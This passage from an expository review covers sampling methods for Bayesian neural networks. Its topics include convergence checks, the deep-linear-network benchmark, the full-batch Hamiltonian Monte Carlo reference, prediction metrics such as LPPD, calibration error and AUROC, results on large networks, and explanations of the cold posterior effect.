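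Paulin and colleagues started four chains from small random perturbations of one averaged network and found R̂ values close to 1 for the training loss. They repeated this from 16 averaged networks. The result is evidence that their sampler explores the restricted region around each network, as intended, but it can't show whether the chains cover the whole posterior.

### Testing a sampler against a known answer

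A more direct test uses a model for which some property of the posterior is known exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built such a test from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row without any nonlinearity. The network computes the same function as a single matrix, but many combinations of weights give the same product, so the loss has flat directions like those of ordinary networks. Recent theorems give the exact local learning coefficient for these networks, which measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks.

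The test has four steps.

1. Generate weights that fit the target function perfectly and calculate their exact coefficient λ.
2. Start a sampler there, with a Gaussian prior that keeps it nearby.
3. Estimate λ from the average rise in the loss along the chain, using the method described earlier.
4. Compare the estimate with the exact value.

The running example shows how this detects a distribution of the wrong width. For N = 1,000, the estimator's target distribution has variance log(N)/N, or 0.0069. The average loss is then 0.00345 above its minimum, and multiplying this difference by N/log N gives the correct λ = ½. If minibatch noise doubled the variance, the estimate would be 1, which must be wrong for a model with one weight because λ cannot exceed half the number of weights.

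Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD, SGHMC, the thermostat method and two adaptive versions of SGLD on networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. One adaptive version scales each weight's step as the optimiser RMSProp does, dividing by the recent root-mean-square gradient. The other scales steps similarly to Adam. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. The adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs.

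Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are obvious. When its step size is too large, its estimates rise far above the theoretical maximum and the loss spikes sharply. The Adam version deteriorates gradually, with no clear warning. The RMSProp version was also more consistent on individual attention heads of a small language model, where no exact answer is available.

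The samplers' accuracy depended on how flat the loss was. SGLD underestimated λ at the perfect fits where λ was lowest but was accurate at more typical ones, where the adaptive versions overestimated it. Hitchcock and Hoogland could test the typical fits only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation becomes too slow for larger networks.

A correct estimate of λ does not show that the samples are right, because the estimate depends only on the average loss. Suppose two weights both have curvature 1, and a sampler gives one of them twice the correct variance but never moves the other. The average loss is still exactly right, and so is the estimate. The benchmark also tests only the region around the starting point. This restriction is deliberate, because the gradients of a deep linear network grow too fast for the usual convergence theorems, and SGLD can in theory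 diverge even with full gradients.

### Full-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

For ordinary networks, the closest substitute for a known answer is a very long run of a sampler without minibatch noise. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with full gradients and a Metropolis–Hastings test on 512 specialised processors. Their main network was a 20-layer ResNet trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation (the random cropping and flipping of training images) and replaced batch normalisation because both make the likelihood hard to define.

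Izmailov and colleagues computed 70,248 gradients on the full data set for each sample. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. This took about 61 million passes through the data, whereas ordinary training takes perhaps a few hundred. They proposed the method as a reference for judging methods that need less computation and considered it impractical for ordinary use.

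R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and for 98% in a second experiment that classified film reviews. R̂ was also low for most weights, but very large for some. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the chains mixed well in their predictions but imperfectly in their weights.

They then used two measures to compare less computationally intensive methods with the reference. Agreement is the share of images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. For example, forecasts of 90% and 80% for the same binary outcome have a total variation of ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The first row below compares one Hamiltonian chain with the other two, so it indicates how closely the reference's own chains agree. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent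 Gaussian to each weight by optimisation.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One network, SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
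| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |

Cyclical SGHMC came closest to the reference on every comparison. Izmailov and colleagues write that the deep ensemble beat SGLD and SGHMC in total variation on ordinary images, but their figures show SGLD and SGHMC slightly ahead. On corrupted images, the ensemble agreed with the reference slightly more often than those two did. The ensemble was also much closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference, although many researchers consider variational inference, but not ensembles, Bayesian.

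On CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, blur and similar defects, the reference was less accurate than every method that needed less compute, including a single network. Closer agreement with the posterior therefore did not mean better predictions. This can happen, for example, when a pixel is always black in the training data. Its weights never affect the training loss, so they keep their prior distribution in the posterior samples, while ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them to zero. Noise in that pixel then changes the posterior samples' predictions but not the trained network's.

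*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the published chains on these corrupted images. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. The chains' accuracy differed by up to 8 percentage points on some of the most severe corruptions.

To check whether the limited number of samples could explain this, Sharma and colleagues drew new sets of samples from the first chain with replacement. These sets agreed on more than 94% of images under every corruption. The team concluded that each chain had explored a different part of the posterior. Resampling treats the samples in a chain as independent, so it understates the random error if they are correlated. Even then, a single chain contained too little information to represent the posterior.

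The reference is therefore fairly reliable on ordinary test images and much less so on unfamiliar ones, where uncertainty estimates matter most. But its low average accuracy on corrupted images is probably not due to one unusual chain, because the standard deviation between chains was 0.9 percentage points and SGLD's accuracy was almost 8 points higher.

### Measuring the quality of predictions

The log predictive density (LPPD) scores the probabilities that the predictive average gave to the actual outcomes. For n held-out observations and M sets of weights,

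LPPD = (1/n) Σᵢ log( (1/M) Σₘ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₘ) ).

Suppose two networks forecast rain with probabilities of 90% and 70% on a day when it rains. The average is 80%, which scores log 0.8 = −0.223. The next day they forecast rain with probabilities of 60% and 20%, and it stays dry. The average probability of rain is 40%, so the probability of a dry day is 60%, which scores log 0.6 = −0.511. The LPPD is the mean of the two scores, −0.367.

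Scored separately over the two days, the networks would get −0.511 and −0.290, respectively, for a mean of −0.400. Because the logarithm is concave, the predictive average always scores at least as well as the mean of the individual scores, but it can score worse than the best network.

Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. The usual version sorts forecasts into bins and computes

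Σ_b (n_b/n) |stated probability in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b. Suppose a service forecasts a 90% chance of rain on 60 days, of which 48 are wet, and a 30% chance on 40 days, of which 12 are wet. The first group is off by 10 percentage points and the second is exactly right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. For image classification, the stated probability is usually that of the predicted class, and the observed frequency is the share of correct predictions.

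A low calibration error doesn't make forecasts useful. It rained on 60 of the 100 days, so a service that always forecast 60% would have a calibration error of zero without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. Its LPPD would be −0.673, worse than the miscalibrated service's −0.571. An evaluation should therefore include both measures.

To test whether a network detects unfamiliar inputs, researchers give it familiar and unfamiliar examples and rank them all by its uncertainty. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose the network's confidence is 95% and 70% on two familiar images, and 80% and 40% on two unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar image has the lower confidence in three of the four possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends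 only on the ranking, so a network can score perfectly even if all its stated probabilities are far too high.

Izmailov and colleagues used the confidence of the predictive average to separate CIFAR-10 images from those in two other collections. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an AUROC of 0.857 and the deep ensemble 0.853. On photographs of house numbers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A method designed for this task scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on the house numbers. Confidence in the average also mixes noise in the outcomes with disagreement between samples, as in the earlier example of two days with the same 50% forecast. Ranking inputs by disagreement alone may work better when some familiar inputs are ambiguous.

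None of these measures shows that the samples follow the posterior. Sommer and colleagues make this point about LPPD, one of their main measures. Sharma and colleagues give an example with SWAG. Fitting its Gaussian only to the weights in the input layer and first block of an image network gave a better log loss than fitting it to all the weights, and used about one eleventh of the memory. The smaller version does not represent uncertainty about the remaining weights.

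### Results on larger networks

Sommer and Rügamer collected results from networks with millions of weights to support their case for sampling. For the first three networks, the table uses figures from the original papers, which are more precise. The baseline is a deep ensemble for the first two, an averaged network (SWA) for the third and ordinary SGD for the last.

| Network | Sampled weights | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
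|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | LPPD | −0.303 | −0.260 |
| | | Accuracy | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | LPPD | −0.986 | −0.771 |
| | | Accuracy | 76.9% | 77.3% |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.562 | 0.309 |
| | | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | AUROC, unfamiliar text | 0.80 | 0.95 |
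| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The first two rows come from Sommer and colleagues' microcanonical sampler. It clearly beats the ensemble on LPPD, but other samplers also did well. On ResNet-18, SGLD with a cyclical step size was slightly ahead, with an LPPD of −0.258. The chains start from trained networks, so with as many chains as ensemble members, sampling uses more compute than training the ensemble. A fairer test would spend the extra compute on a larger ensemble.

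Paulin and colleagues trained the 73-million-weight network for 30 passes through the data and then sampled for another 60, so the sampled model used three times as much compute as its baseline. The same 90 passes could have trained an ensemble of three separate networks, which might have achieved part of the improvement in log loss, but the experiment included no ensembles. The comparison also used only four runs, though the improvement is large compared with the variation between them.

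Their sampled network reached 89.8% accuracy with 60 passes, slightly above the 89.6% from Izmailov and colleagues' 61 million. The 60-pass network was much larger and trained on all 50,000 images, so its accuracy doesn't show that it sampled the posterior equally well.

Sommer and Rügamer describe sampling as consistently equal or superior to the baselines, but the language model is an exception. Sampling improved its recognition of unfamiliar text but worsened its predictions. If its loss on English text is the usual average negative log probability per token, the typical probability given to the correct next token fell by 18%. This tradeoff might be acceptable to a user who needs only a warning about unfamiliar inputs, but probably not to one who needs good text predictions. The summary gives no compute budget for either method.

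Tuning can also make comparisons unequal. In a smaller image experiment, Sommer and colleagues reported each sampler's best result over a grid of step sizes, but the compute budget for a single run doesn't include that search. Their automatic tuner reduces the need for such a search. On a language model with 10.8 million weights, they varied the initial step size over four orders of magnitude, and the microcanonical sampler beat the ensemble baseline across the whole range. SGHMC became much worse when the step size was badly chosen.

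### Whether sampling costs as much as training

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes roughly as long as optimisation once each chain has a good starting point, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. The claim is plausible for short chains near trained networks. On the small aerofoil data set described earlier, one sampled chain matched a large ensemble and took less time.

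But sampling starts from the trained weights, so if it takes as long as training, the total compute is twice that of training alone. In Paulin and colleagues' experiments, the total was three times that of training alone. For a model that makes many predictions, running every saved set of weights can also easily use more compute than any amount saved in training.

The claim is also that the samples are useful, not that they are known to follow the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network, but argue that an imperfect sampler is still better than a more restrictive approximation. The results above give this some support, especially for LPPD. They don't establish that a few dozen passes can replace the enormous reference runs, whose chains still differed on unfamiliar images.

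### The cold posterior effect

If a model and its prior are reasonable, one would expect the posterior to give better predictions than an artificially narrow version of it. Wenzel and co-authors reported the opposite for several networks in 2020. They sampled from a tempered posterior,

p_T(θ | 𝒟) ∝ [ p(𝒟 | θ) p(θ) ]^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. The ordinary posterior has T = 1, and lower temperatures concentrate the distribution around the best-fitting weights. In the running example the variance is 0.001 × T, so at T = ¼ it is 0.00025. Predictions improved at temperatures below 1, and at T = 1 they were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. This became known as the cold posterior effect, and researchers have proposed four main explanations.

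**Data augmentation.** Random crops and flips give the network more information than the original images alone, but the usual formula still includes only N observations. If each image and its altered copies were worth four independent images, the correct posterior would be the one at T = ¼, which has a quarter of the variance. The copies are not independent, so nobody knows the right factor. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and co-authors' code and found that the cold posterior effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Batch normalisation, another suspected cause, made little difference.

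The likelihood may assume more noise than the data contain. If the observations in the running example have variance ¼ but the model still assumes 1, the sandwich variance is 0.00025, a quarter of the posterior variance, and T = ¼ again corrects the width. Similarly, carefully labelled images may have less label noise than a standard classification likelihood allows for. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood together.

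Wenzel and co-authors suspected that the usual Gaussian priors put too much probability on poor functions. Izmailov and colleagues got better results than SGD at every Gaussian width they tried. On film reviews, a Gaussian, a mixture of two Gaussians and a heavier-tailed logistic prior gave log predictive densities of −0.311, −0.317 and −0.304. These small differences suggest that the prior was not a serious problem in their experiments. All three priors treat the weights as independent, though, so the tests provide little evidence about priors with more structure.

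**Sampler error.** Minibatch noise makes SGLD's distribution too wide, and a lower temperature can compensate. In the running example with B = 16 and ε = 8 × 10⁻⁶, SGLD has a variance of 0.0015 at T = 1, while the posterior variance is 0.001. Minibatch noise accounts for the extra 0.0005. Lowering the temperature to ½ halves the contribution of the noise that SGLD injects, which brings the total back to 0.001. A researcher who compared only predictions might conclude that the posterior was too wide, when the sampler caused the excess. But the same code showed no cold posterior effect when rerun without augmentation, so sampler error alone cannot explain the original image results.

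The reference sampler provides a test without minibatch noise or augmentation. On film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log predictive density of the temperatures they tried, although calibration was slightly better at lower ones. They concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation.

Evidence from smaller models suggests this is not the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on three regression data sets without augmentation, and multiplied the log likelihood by a factor chosen for its performance on held-out data. The factor was 1 for Boston housing, 6 for yacht resistance and 8 for building energy use, so a sharper likelihood helped on two of the three, even with full gradients. The factor changes the weight of the data relative to the prior, so either the likelihood or the prior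 could be responsible.

In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, lower temperatures also made predictions more robust to noise in the test images, although they were not needed for ordinary images. The best temperature can therefore depend on the test data as well as the model. Choosing the temperature by held-out performance is a reasonable way to improve predictions, but the spread of the resulting samples no longer has a fixed interpretation as posterior uncertainty.
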